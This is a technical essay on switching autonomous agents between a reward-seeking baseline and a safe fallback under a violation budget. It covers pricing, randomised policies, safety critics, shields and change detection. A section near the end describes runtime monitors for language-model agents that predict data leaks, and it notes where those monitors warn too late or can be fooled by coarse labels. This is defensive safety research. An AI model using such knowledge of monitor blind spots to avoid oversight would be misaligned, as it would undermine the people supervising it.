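The penalty per violation, λ, has to be set to match the budget, ε. If the best rule for some λ produces exactly ε expected violations, no other rule within the budget can have a higher expected reward, for the same reason as with separate decisions. This penalty is usually moderate, whereas the one Miller and colleagues use to rule out violations completely has to outweigh every reward in a run.

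### A two-stage example

Suppose that a run has two stages. The second is hard or easy with equal probability, and the agent finds out which when it gets there. The fallback gains nothing and risks nothing, and the choice in stage one has no effect on stage two. The baseline has the following gains and risks:

| Situation | Probability | Gain | Risk | Gain per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
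| Stage two, hard | 0.5 | 5 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Stage two, easy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 80 |

An agent that always uses the baseline gains 3.9 on average, with 0.05 expected violations. With a budget of 0.03, the best rule is to use the fallback in stage one and the baseline throughout stage two. This rule has 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.03 expected violations and gains 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.9 on average. Any penalty per violation between 50 and 80 produces this rule.

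Under the rule, the agent takes a risk of 0.05 in the hard case but not a risk of 0.02 in stage one. If a designer instead capped the risk of each step at 0.02, the agent would use the baseline in stage one and in the easy case, but not in the hard case, for a gain of 1.4. The cap leaves part of the budget unused, since it allows only 0.025 expected violations, but that explains little of the difference in gain, because an agent that used the baseline only in the hard case would also have 0.025 expected violations and would gain 2.5.

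If the budget rises to 0.035, the additional 0.005 is a quarter of the risk of stage one, so the agent uses the baseline there a quarter of the time, which brings the gain to 3.15. The penalty per unit of risk is then exactly 50, which makes both choices in stage one equally good.

### What the agent will do later

Later terms usually affect the comparison between policies. They cancel in that example because what happens after stage one is the same whichever policy acts. Suppose the delivery robot has a penalty of 50 per violation and has to decide whether to enter a street. Its fallback is to turn back, which has no gain or risk, and it can still do so halfway down the street. The table gives the baseline's gain and risk on each half of two streets.

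| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Street A | Gain 1, risk 0 | Gain 2, risk 0.10 |
| Street B | Gain 0, risk 0.01 | Gain 3, risk 0.01 |

The value of entering, after paying for violations, depends on what the designer assumes about the second half:

| Assumption | Street A | Street B |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline continues | −2 | 2 |
| The fallback takes over | 1 | −0.5 |
| The agent makes the better choice | 1 | 2 |

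The robot should enter both street A and street B. If it scores them assuming the baseline runs forever, it stays out of street A, even though it could make the first delivery there and turn back. It stays out of street B, where the gain comes only after some risk, if it assumes the fallback runs forever.

The recoverable-set check assumes that the fallback runs forever because its purpose is to prove that a safe way out exists. The same assumption is a reasonable starting point for a budget. After subtracting the penalty for violations, an agent that switches by this score does at least as well as one that always uses the fallback. The designer can then recompute the score with the future rewards and violations under the new rule, and repeat. No round makes the rule worse, and with finitely many states the process ends at the best rule for that penalty. In larger systems the agent has to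 learn R and C from data, and errors in those estimates can cancel the advantage.

### One coin toss is enough

With a budget of 0.035, the agent in the two-stage example has to randomise, but only in stage one. This is an instance of a 1985 result by Beutler and Ross that, with one constraint, some best policy is either deterministic or a mixture of two deterministic policies that differ in a single state. Altman's 1999 book covers the general theory with several constraints, and Feinberg and Rothblum later showed how to split a randomised policy into deterministic ones, each differing from the next in exactly one state.

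For a model with finitely many states and actions, the result follows from counting. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times in a run that the agent chooses a in state s. The total reward and the number of violations are both weighted sums of these values, so finding the best policy is a linear program. It has one equation per state, which requires the agent to enter and leave the state equally often, plus one for the budget. (The start and end of the run count as an entrance and an exit.) If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more nonzero values than equations, which here means at most one more than the number of states. Every state that the agent visits needs at least one nonzero value, so at most one state can have two, and the agent randomises only there.

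Luo and Pappas (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints*, give the weights for the mixture. They study a transmitter that reports on several changing processes and may use the channel only a limited share of the time. If one deterministic policy has a constrained cost C₋ above the budget and the other has C₊ below it, the first gets the weight

q = (ε − C₊) / (C₋ − C₊)

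In the two-stage example, this is (0.035 − 0.03)/(0.05 − 0.03) = 0.25.

They also found a fast way to search for the price. In the two-stage example, the search starts with the two extremes, always using the baseline (gain 3.9, violations 0.05) and always using the fallback (zero for both). Their priced totals are equal when λ = 3.9/0.05 = 78. The best policy at that price uses the baseline only in stage two and has 0.03 violations, so it replaces the always-fallback policy as the one below the budget. The two remaining policies have equal priced totals when λ = 1/0.02 = 50. No other policy does better at that price, so the search ends after two steps. The more common method, halving the interval of possible prices until it is small enough, would take many more.

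The agent can toss the coin at the start of each run or whenever it reaches the state in question. The two methods can have the same expected reward and violations, though they may need different probabilities if the state comes up more than once in a run. However, they distribute the risk differently, because a toss at the start puts all the additional risk into some of the runs.

More constraints require more policies in the mixture. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2012), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints*, prove this for an agent that repeatedly chooses which of several processes to advance. With W constraints, there is an optimal solution in which the agent randomly picks one of W + 1 fixed priority rules before it starts. Each rule is optimal for its own set of penalty weights on the constraints.

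Randomising is unnecessary if the model is *atomless*, meaning that no single state has positive probability at the start or after any action. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, show that some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is then optimal, under some technical conditions. The reason is similar to the one for separate decisions. If stage one came with a continuous sensor reading unrelated to risk, the agent could use the baseline whenever the reading fell in the lowest quarter of its distribution, instead of randomising.

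### When the rule is a threshold in the state

The price rule always compares a score with a threshold, but computing the score means solving the whole decision problem. It would be simpler to hand over whenever some measured quantity, such as wear or temperature, passed a fixed level. Let x be such a quantity, with higher values closer to failure. The best rule for a given price is a threshold on x if three conditions hold:

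1. Under either policy, a higher x means a lower reward now (after paying for violations) and a greater chance of ending up above any given level at the next step.
2. The fallback's advantage in immediate priced reward grows with x, or at least doesn't shrink.
3. The same is true of its advantage in avoiding bad states. For every level k, the difference P(next x ≥ k | baseline) − P(next x ≥ k | fallback) doesn't shrink as x rises.

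The first condition means transitions preserve the order of the states, so the value V falls as x rises. The other two are versions of *increasing differences*. Together they ensure that the total advantage of switching, including its effect on later steps, never shrinks as x rises, so it can change from negative to positive only once. In a run of fixed length, the threshold may still vary from step to step.

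*Fast Adaptation of Activity Sensing Policies in Mobile Devices* (Abu Alsheikh, Niyato and colleagues, 2016) proves a result of this kind for a phone that tracks its owner's activity. At each step the phone is either active, which uses battery and mobile data, or asleep, in which case it misses the activity. The aim is to miss as little as possible within a data limit. The best policy mixes two policies, each of which activates the phone when its battery level is above a threshold. Knowing this in advance speeds up learning, because the phone only has to search among threshold policies.

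The second condition often fails close to an accident, where the fallback can no longer do much to prevent it. Suppose a machine has five levels of wear and one decision left, switching loses 1 unit of reward, and the penalty for a violation is 20 units. Switching is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of a violation by more than 0.05.

| Wear | Baseline risk | Fallback risk | Reduction | Hand over? |
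|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | No |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | No |

The best rule hands over at levels 3 and 4 but not at level 5, where a violation is almost certain under either policy. A designer who considered only thresholds on wear would miss this rule, which applies a threshold to the risk reduction instead.

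Many people would object to a machine that goes back to its usual policy just before it fails. Sometimes the reason is that the designer has defined the violation badly. Braking too late to avoid a collision still reduces the speed of impact, but a count of collisions doesn't measure that. If severity matters, the designer should weight violations by it, and the switching rule may then change from an interval back to a threshold.

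### Limiting the chance of any violation

All of this assumes a limit on the expected number of violations. To limit the probability that a run contains any violation, the designer can record in the state whether one has already happened and count only the first. The expected count then equals that probability, so the price rule and the mixture result both still apply. This change at most doubles the number of states.

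In the two-stage example, this changes little. With a limit of 0.035, the agent uses the baseline in stage one 26% of the time instead of 25%, because violations in both stages of the same run now count as one. But after a violation, further ones in that run don't count toward the limit, so the agent uses the baseline wherever that brings more reward.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study a stricter limit, which requires that from every safe state, the probability of leaving the safe region within the next T steps is at most α. They prove that at least one optimal policy tosses a biased coin in each state to choose between at most two actions, with the actions and the bias depending on the state.

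Two actions are enough to get the highest expected reward for a required level of safety. Each action available in a state has an expected future reward and a probability of staying safe, which together can be plotted as a point on a graph. Randomising among actions gives a weighted average of their points, so the available combinations fill the region that the points enclose. The highest reward for the required level of safety is on the edge of that region, and every point on the edge is either one of the original points or on a line between two of them.

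Each state may need its own coin, unlike in Beutler and Ross's result, because this limit must hold starting from each safe state, not just once for the whole run. If α is zero, the agent needs no coin, because both actions in any toss would have to be safe and it can take the better one.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the benefit of randomizing with a simulated point that has to reach a goal beyond some dangerous regions. The best deterministic policy they found with violations in 17% of runs always took a detour and earned an average reward of 0.87. A policy that chose its route by coin toss had the same violation rate but earned 1.83. It cut between the dangerous regions in some runs and took a more cautious detour in the others. The advantage disappeared once the allowed violation rate reached about 22%, because a deterministic policy could then take the short cut every time.

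Finding the exact coin-flip probability for every state is impractical in large systems. Shen and colleagues therefore used existing methods to train several policies, each for a different limit, and mixed the best pair with a fixed probability. They tested this on a standard robot-navigation benchmark, with limits on expected cost. As expected, mixing raised the reward only at limits where the curve of reward against the limit bends upward. A mixture of two policies lies on the straight line between them, and that line is above the curve only where the curve bends upward.

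### Switching by the budget that remains

Computing a price requires a model of the run, or a lot of training for one particular budget. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an agent that could accept a new limit after training. From recorded data, they train one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost, which play the parts of baseline and fallback. At each step, the agent does the following:

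1. For each policy's proposed action, it estimates the future cost of taking that action and then using the fallback for the rest of the run. It adds the cost incurred so far.
2. It discards actions for which the total is over the limit.
3. It takes the remaining action with the highest estimated future reward.
4. If no action remains, it takes the one with the lowest estimated cost.

The reward estimate in step 3 comes from training the baseline, so it assumes that the baseline will act for the rest of the run. This contradicts the cost estimate, which assumes that the fallback will. The method also spends its budget as soon as it can. In the two-stage example with a budget of 0.03, it would use the baseline in stage one, because 0.02 is within the limit, and then have to use the fallback in the hard case. The gain would be about 1.4 instead of 2.9.

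Chemingui and colleagues prove that, if the cost estimates are exact, the expected cost of a run of T steps exceeds the chosen limit, or the lowest achievable cost if that is higher, by at most T × v. Here v is the largest difference in lowest achievable future cost between two states that the same action can lead to, so it measures how much luck matters in a single step. If every action has one definite result, v is zero and the agent keeps to the limit. The guarantee suits costs such as battery charge, which an agent uses fairly predictably.

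The guarantee is useless for rare accidents, where the next state either contains a violation or doesn't. In that case v is at least 1, so the bound allows a violation at every step. The agent can also exceed its budget in practice. Suppose a run has 100 steps, the baseline has a risk of 0.02 at each, the fallback has none, and the budget is 0.03. Until a violation occurs, the agent has used none of its budget and one more step adds only 0.02, so it continues with the baseline. The probability of a violation during the run is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. To avoid this, the agent should subtract 0.02 from the budget for each step under the baseline, whether or not a violation occurs.

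The experiments covered 38 simulated robotics and driving tasks in which costs accumulate over a run. The researchers tested two versions of the method, one based on implicit Q-learning and the other combining an actor-critic algorithm with imitation of the recorded data. The table shows how many tasks each version completed with an average cost within the limit, compared with a constrained decision transformer, which can also accept a new limit after training. In each row, the higher limit applies to a group of harder tasks.

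| Cost limits | First version | Second version | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

In the main comparison, which averages over three limits, the two versions met the constraint in 34 and 30 tasks, and the transformer in 19. Switching clearly helped, but at the tightest limits both versions failed in more than half of the tasks. Chemingui and colleagues point out that the benchmark was designed for higher limits. These results are based on averages over 20 runs from each of three training sessions, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit even in tasks where the constraint was met.

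They also tried estimating the future cost and reward of each policy separately instead of mixing assumptions. This was much more cautious and earned less, probably because estimation errors pushed the estimated cost of too many actions over the limit. So a score based on a wrong assumption about the future can work better if it is easier to estimate.

### One choice for the whole run

An agent that is still learning has no reliable baseline, but its designer may need the constraint to hold from the first run. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024) addresses this for tasks with deadlines, written in a formal language called temporal logic. For example, the agent might have to reach a pickup point within 20 steps, a delivery point within the next 20 and the base within 20 more. A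 violation is a run in which the agent doesn't complete the task. The fallback is a fixed policy that always heads for completion, and the baseline is a policy learning to maximise reward.

Before each run, the agent chooses the fallback with probability

min(1, p / L)

where p is the required probability of completing the task and L is a cautious estimate of how often the fallback completes it. The product of L and this probability is p whenever L is above p, so the requirement holds even if the agent fails in every run under the baseline. The agent calculates L from the fallback's record, using the lower end of a 99% confidence interval.

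Suppose p is 0.80 and the fallback succeeds 95% of the time. After 19 successes in 20 runs, L is only 0.68, so the agent always uses the fallback. After 95 successes in 100 runs, L is 0.86 and the agent uses the fallback in 93% of runs. After 950 successes in 1,000 runs, it uses the fallback in 86% of runs, close to the 84% that would be enough if the agent knew the fallback's true success rate.

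The guarantee requires that the fallback succeed with probability at least p from every starting state. Lin and colleagues check this in advance from partial knowledge of how the robot moves, and the result depends on the method of calculation. For a shorter task with 17 steps left, a quick formula guaranteed a success probability of only 0.36 from the base, while a slower step-by-step calculation guaranteed 0.80. The 99% confidence level applies to a single interval, but the agent recalculates the interval after every run under the fallback, so the chance that L is too high at some point is greater than 1%.

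In ten training sessions with a simulated robot on an 8×8 grid, each with 1,000 runs of 62 steps, the method kept the rate of completed tasks close to the requirement. An earlier method that keeps a single policy was over-cautious and collected less reward. But like random mixing for separate decisions, a coin toss before the run ignores everything the agent learns during the run, so it can't save the fallback for the runs that need it. The one exception is that the agent goes back to seeking reward as soon as it has completed the task.

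### Bad luck and broken limits

A policy that meets its budget on average may look reckless in a particular run. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that must choose between two tunnels. Tunnel A has the higher reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks do 10 units of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected damage is 5. Before choosing, the rover gets a reading of tunnel A that is right 80% of the time.

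If the reading indicates rocks, the expected damage in tunnel A is 8, which is over the limit. The best policy may still send the rover into tunnel A, because the expected damage is only 2 in the other half of runs, when the reading indicates no rocks, and the average is exactly 5. In half of all runs, the rover therefore enters a tunnel where the expected damage is known to be over the limit, even though a tunnel without rocks is available. Ho and colleagues call this *stochastic self-destruction*. Banning coin tosses doesn't prevent it, because the policy in this example is already deterministic.

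The plan can also change partway through. A rover that replans after a bad reading, with the same limit of 5, will choose the safer tunnel. Ho and colleagues show that such a rover can earn less than one that chose differently from the start. Replanning with the same penalty λ, instead of the same limit, avoids this conflict because the best rule for a fixed penalty is also the best from every later state. But it doesn't stop the rover from entering the rocky tunnel.

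They solve this by applying the limit again at every step. The expected cost of the steps already taken plus the expected cost of those to come must always be within the original limit. The agent subtracts each step's expected cost from its budget as it goes, so good luck doesn't leave it with a larger budget. After a reading that indicates rocks, the rover has to choose tunnel B.

This also removes the need to randomise. The constraint has to hold after every action the agent might take, so any two actions it could randomise between must each be acceptable, and it can take the one with the higher reward. In the reported tests, the rewards were competitive with those under the ordinary constraint.

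In other problems the loss is large. In the two-stage example with a budget of 0.03, the baseline's risk is 0.05 once the agent discovers that stage two is hard, so the repeated limit rules it out there. The best remaining plan uses the baseline in stage one and in the easy case. It gains 1.4, which is less than half of the 2.9 that the average constraint allows and the same as with the cap of 0.02 on each step.

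Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on what a run represents. If the hard and easy cases are routine jobs in a large fleet, the owner experiences the average, and taking more risk on jobs with higher rewards makes sense. If the run is a single mission with one rover, an owner whose rover gets a bad reading gains nothing from the damage it would have avoided after a better one.

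## Estimating risk while the agent runs

The rules for spending a budget require an estimate of future violations at every step, but a running agent rarely has a model that provides one. It has to compute a score from its observations before its next action is due. The score can predict violations directly, measure an indirect sign of trouble such as an unfamiliar input, or accumulate evidence that the baseline no longer works as it used to.

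### Learning to predict violations

A *safety critic* is a function, usually a neural network, that predicts the chance of a future violation if the agent takes action a in state s. Let v be 1 if s is itself a violation and 0 otherwise, and let γ be a discount factor. The critic should satisfy

Q(s, a) = v + (1 − v) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent takes there. A violation ends the run and has the value 1. Any other state gets the discounted average of the value one step later. Training adjusts the network until the two sides roughly agree on recorded steps.

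With γ = 1, Q is the probability that the rest of the run contains a violation. With a smaller γ, Q also depends on how soon the violation comes. At γ = 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen in 10 steps gives Q = 0.35, and one in 30 steps gives Q = 0.04. A threshold on the critic therefore also limits how long before a violation the agent can switch to the fallback.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses a critic to switch policies on robots that are still learning. The baseline learns to complete a task, and the fallback learns to lower the critic's value, Q. The fallback takes over whenever the baseline proposes an action with Q above a fixed threshold. Before the robot starts, the critic and the fallback train on recorded steps that include violations. In some tasks, the researchers collected these steps by deliberately steering towards obstacles.

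In six simulated tasks, the method traded off successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. On a real surgical robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it was about three times more efficient. On one simulated task, skipping the advance training made the results much worse, but freezing the critic and the fallback after that training did far less harm. In most tasks, the fallback was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger, but either the handover came too late or the learned fallback wasn't good enough.

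This rule uses only the risk of the baseline's action. To switch based on risk reduction, a designer can also score the fallback's action with the same critic and compare Q(s, baseline) − Q(s, fallback) with the threshold.

### Rare violations and changed rules

Suppose a manoeuvre causes a violation once in 1,000 attempts. A record of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no violations, and a critic trained on a record without violations will estimate the risk as near zero. The error spreads to earlier states because the critic bases each state's estimate on those of the states that follow.

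A common remedy is to train on violations more often than they occur, but this creates the opposite error. If the designer keeps every violation but only one in 100 safe attempts, the manoeuvre appears to have a risk of 9% instead of 0.1%. Dividing the estimated odds by 100 corrects this. Steering a robot at obstacles distorts the estimates less, because it selects data by state and action, which are inputs to the critic, rather than by outcome.

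The critic's predictions also depend on the switching rule used during training. Suppose a robot passes through state A and then state B, where the risk is 0.40 under the baseline and 0.02 under the fallback. With γ = 1 and a threshold of 0.10, the fallback always acts in B, so the critic correctly learns that using the baseline in A carries a risk of 0.02. If the designer later raises the threshold to 0.50, the baseline also acts in B, and the risk from A rises to 0.40, but the critic still predicts 0.02. A critic trained on the baseline alone predicts a risk of 0.40 in A, so a rule with a threshold of 0.10 switches to the fallback in A, one step earlier than necessary.

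Thananjeyan and colleagues avoid this mismatch by training on data from the combined system as it runs, but one bias remains. If the critic overestimates the baseline's risk in some state, the fallback always acts there, so no new data on the baseline arrives to correct the estimate. If the critic underestimates the risk, the baseline keeps acting and the new data corrects the estimate, though some violations occur in the process. Calibration on held-out runs can adjust the threshold for these errors, but it can't correct the critic's ranking of states.

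### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreement

When there are no violations to learn from, the designer can look for signs that the baseline can't handle its current situation. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three such signs for Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the quality at which to download each few seconds of a video. Their fallback is a simple rule based on how much video is already buffered. Pensieve beat this rule on all six datasets when network conditions matched its training, but otherwise it usually did worse than the rule and sometimes worse than random choices.

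The three signals were:

- *Novelty*: a classifier trained on recent download speeds reports whether the current speeds resemble the training data.
- *Policy disagreement*: five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting points, propose actions, and the signal measures how far apart the proposals are.
- *Value disagreement*: five networks predict the future reward under a single policy, and the signal measures how far apart the predictions are.

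The novelty version hands over only after three alarms in a row, to avoid reacting to one odd measurement. Suppose the detector raises an alarm on 5% of familiar steps and 80% of unfamiliar steps, independently each time. Waiting for three in a row then increases the average time to a needless handover from 20 steps to about 8,400, and the average time to a justified one from 1.25 steps to 4.8. The actual reduction in needless handovers is smaller because successive alarms use overlapping data, so one odd measurement can trigger several.

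For a fair comparison, the researchers set the thresholds so that all three versions did equally well under familiar conditions, then tested them on 30 mismatched pairs of training and test data. Every version improved on Pensieve's worst, mean and median results. Policy disagreement was the least reliable, with a mean below that of random choices. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies had learned different but equally good policies. Such copies disagree even under familiar conditions, so the designer has to set a loose threshold. Novelty had the best mean and worst-case results, while value disagreement had the best single result.

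None of these signals measures risk reduction. The invented figures below show how the two can come apart for a self-driving car.

| Situation | Uncertainty | Baseline risk | Fallback risk | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar but empty road | High | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Familiar junction where the baseline always brakes late | Low | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Thick fog that blinds both policies | High | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
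| Snow, which only the fallback can handle | High | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

A rule based on uncertainty switches to the fallback on the empty road, where switching has no benefit, and keeps the baseline at the junction. An ensemble's members won't disagree at the junction if they all learned the same mistake from the same data. Switching on novelty probably worked for video streaming because the fallback, a buffer rule, doesn't depend on training data, so unfamiliar conditions mainly hurt the baseline.

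### Distance between the two commands

*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that switches to the fallback when the two policies' commands are far apart. The baseline is a neural network, and the fallback is a linear formula that a program has checked for safety in an approximate model of the system. For a simulated quadcopter with tilt η and rotation speed ω, the fallback's command is −0.48η − 1.29ω, and it replaces the network's command whenever the two differ by more than 0.59.

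An automatic search picks the threshold by running simulations and minimising

log(V + 1) − N/(I + 1)

where V is the number of violations, I the number of interventions, and N the number of interventions that prevented a violation. The formula is meant to put violations first, but it doesn't always do so. With natural logarithms, going from no violations to one adds only 0.69, and a better ratio of necessary interventions can outweigh that. A designer who allows no violations should discard every threshold that produces one before comparing interventions.

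Across eight simulated control systems, the networks alone caused violations in an average of 79 runs per 1,000. With the switching rule there were none, and the rule intervened 313 times per 1,000 runs, compared with 473 for an earlier method based on complicated polynomials. Random thresholds led to 117 violations per 1,000 runs, more than with no switching. The switching rule also made the systems slower to settle. They took 23.6 steps on average instead of 13.3, nearly as many as the 25.1 under the fallback alone.

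If a system completes 1,000 runs without a failure, this shows with 95% confidence only that its risk is at most about 0.3% per run. Checking the fallback doesn't test the switching condition, which is a rule of thumb. Two policies may give very different commands and both be safe, such as when they pass an obstacle on opposite sides, but at the edge of a cliff a tiny difference in steering can decide the outcome.

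### A threshold that follows the budget and the traffic

All of these rules use a fixed threshold. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, recalculates it at every step as

threshold = (remaining budget / remaining steps) × g

where g lies between 0 and 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. The score is a cost based on how close the car is to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. With a budget of 2 for 100 steps, the threshold starts at 0.02 if g is 1. If the car has used 1.9 after 50 steps, the threshold is 0.1/50 = 0.002, and dense traffic might halve that to 0.001. When the baseline's action costs more than the threshold, the car takes the available action with the lowest predicted proximity risk.

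In four simulated driving tasks under various traffic conditions, this reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The only comparison was with the same baseline without a switching rule, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from adapting the threshold, and a fixed one might have done nearly as well.

The formula keeps the total within budget if the car can observe and subtract each step's cost, and if the fallback always meets the threshold. If the score is a probability, the agent must subtract the predicted risk at each step, as in Chemingui and colleagues' method. If it subtracted only actual violations, a budget of 0.03 for 100 steps would allow up to a 14% chance of a violation during the run.

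### Predicting violations by language-model agents

A language-model agent can read files, run programs and send emails on a user's behalf. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other can leak the file. Checking each action separately may miss this, so several recent monitors predict what a sequence of actions will lead to. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines such a monitor as a program that computes the probability of a given pattern in the current and next k steps.

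*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, uses recorded runs to estimate the probability that an agent will stay safe from now on. It describes each state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often each state follows each other state. It calculates the probability from these counts, and the monitor intervenes if the result is below a threshold. To avoid treating unseen events as impossible, the method adds one to the count of every physically possible transition. If a state has four possible successors and one of them never appeared in 20 visits, that successor gets a probability of 1/24, or about 4%. This can greatly overstate the risk of rare accidents.

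In the household tests, adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, while the agent completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with the warning. Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a driving simulator, with 30 recorded runs for each scenario. The table shows the average warning time before a violation in three of the seven scenarios, for three values of the required probability of staying safe.

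| Scenario | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Avoiding a collision | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Stopping at a red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |

The monitor gave a warning before every violation, but a warning 0.01 seconds ahead is too late for a car whose brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. The longest warning at a setting without false alarms came 15.84 seconds before the violation. Stricter settings warn earlier but can interrupt safe runs.

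Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, use a similar model for office and programming tasks. They track the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. These three facts determine which of five risk levels the agent is at, the last of which is a violation. If P is the table of transition probabilities between levels, the entries of P⁵ give the chance of reaching a violation within five steps. That chance depends heavily on the kind of task. At the second-lowest level, it is 85% in research and communication tasks but under 5% in system administration and code debugging.

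On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of the violating runs, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% and flagged 38.2%. But much of the monitor's accuracy may come from knowing the type of task. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start would catch 97% of the violating runs in the full dataset and flag 12% of the safe ones. Unlike this rule, the monitor helps determine when to intervene, which matters if the agent should finish as much of the task as it safely can.

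The labels are also coarse because the program that assigns them checks which tools the agent used but not what it wrote, so an email with no private data could still count as a leak. *DreamGuard* (2026) replaces the table of transitions with a learned model of the environment. It allows an action, blocks it, or holds it when the evidence is weak or risk has built up over several steps.

If the fallback is to stop the agent, and stopping is always safe, the baseline's risk is the right score because a handover removes all of it. If the fallback is a warning in the prompt, it removes only part of the risk, and possibly a different share for each type of task, so the designer also needs to measure how often the agent heeds it.

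### Detecting that the baseline has stopped working

So far, we have assumed that the baseline's risk varies from state to state but that the baseline itself stays the same. But a sensor can drift out of alignment, or a software update can introduce a fault, either of which raises the risk in every state. A single near-miss is weak evidence of such a change, so we have to decide how much evidence to collect before switching to the fallback.

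The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a version of this problem in the early 1960s. It assumes the following:

- If the change hasn't happened yet, it happens at each step with a known probability ρ, and it is permanent.
- The observations are independent given the time of the change, with known distributions f₀ before it and f₁ after it.
- A false alarm has a fixed cost, which we can set to 1, and each step of delay after the change costs c.

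Let p be the probability, given everything observed so far, that the change has already happened. At each step, the agent first allows for a new change, then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation x:

p̃ = p + (1 − p)ρ

new p = p̃f₁(x) / [p̃f₁(x) + (1 − p̃)f₀(x)]

Suppose ρ is 0.01, and the fault raises the near-miss rate from 2% to 10% per step. Starting from p = 0.05, the first formula gives 0.0595. After a near-miss, the second gives 0.00595/(0.00595 + 0.01881) = 0.24. Another near-miss on the next step raises p to 0.62, and a third raises it to 0.89. A step without a near-miss is much weaker evidence. One such step after the second near-miss would lower p only from 0.62 to 0.61. Over a long period without near-misses, p settles at about 0.11, where the chance of a new fault at each step raises p as much as the absence of a near-miss lowers it.

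Shiryaev proved that the best rule is to hand over the first time p reaches a fixed threshold. The expected loss of any stopping rule is a weighted average of its loss if the change has already happened and its loss if it hasn't, so it is a straight-line function of p. The lowest expected loss among all rules that wait at least one more step is the minimum of many straight lines, which is a concave curve. Handing over now has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is a straight line. A concave curve lies on or above a straight line over a single interval, so handing over is best on a single interval of p. That interval includes p = 1, where waiting has a loss of at least c and handing over has none. The agent should therefore hand over whenever p is at or above some threshold.

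### How the costs set the threshold

Waiting one more step costs cp in expected delay. It also gives a change that hasn't happened yet a chance ρ(1 − p) of happening during that step, which would turn a false alarm into a correct one. So if cp is less than ρ(1 − p), it is better to wait, and the threshold can't be below ρ/(ρ + c). The best threshold is usually higher because waiting also brings new information. Working it out for the near-miss example gives these values:

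| Cost of a false alarm, in steps of delay | Lower limit ρ/(ρ + c) | Best threshold | When to hand over, starting from p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.17 | First near-miss |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.27 | Second in a row |
| 100 | 0.50 | About 0.8 | Third in a row |

The expected loss from delay depends on how much the fallback reduces risk *after* the change. Suppose the faulty baseline has a violation risk of 0.005 per step, the fallback has a risk of 0.001, and a violation carries a penalty of 1,000. Each step of delay then adds an expected loss of 4, minus any extra reward the faulty baseline still earns. If that extra reward is negligible and a needless handover loses 80, the second row applies. If the fault harms the fallback just as much, as a shared broken sensor might, delay loses nothing and there is no reason to switch.

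A designer who can't quantify the harm of delay can limit false alarms directly. If p is the probability that a change has happened, the chance of a false alarm at handover is 1 − p, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps that chance to at most 10%.

### When nobody knows how often the baseline fails

Shiryaev's rule needs the probability of a change at each step, which is hard to estimate for a new system. The *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, does without it. It keeps a running total W:

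new W = max(0, W + log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)])

and raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. In the near-miss example, a near-miss adds log(0.10/0.02) = 1.61, and a quiet step subtracts 0.085. About 19 quiet steps therefore cancel one near-miss. Because W never falls below zero, a long clean record can't hide a recent fault.

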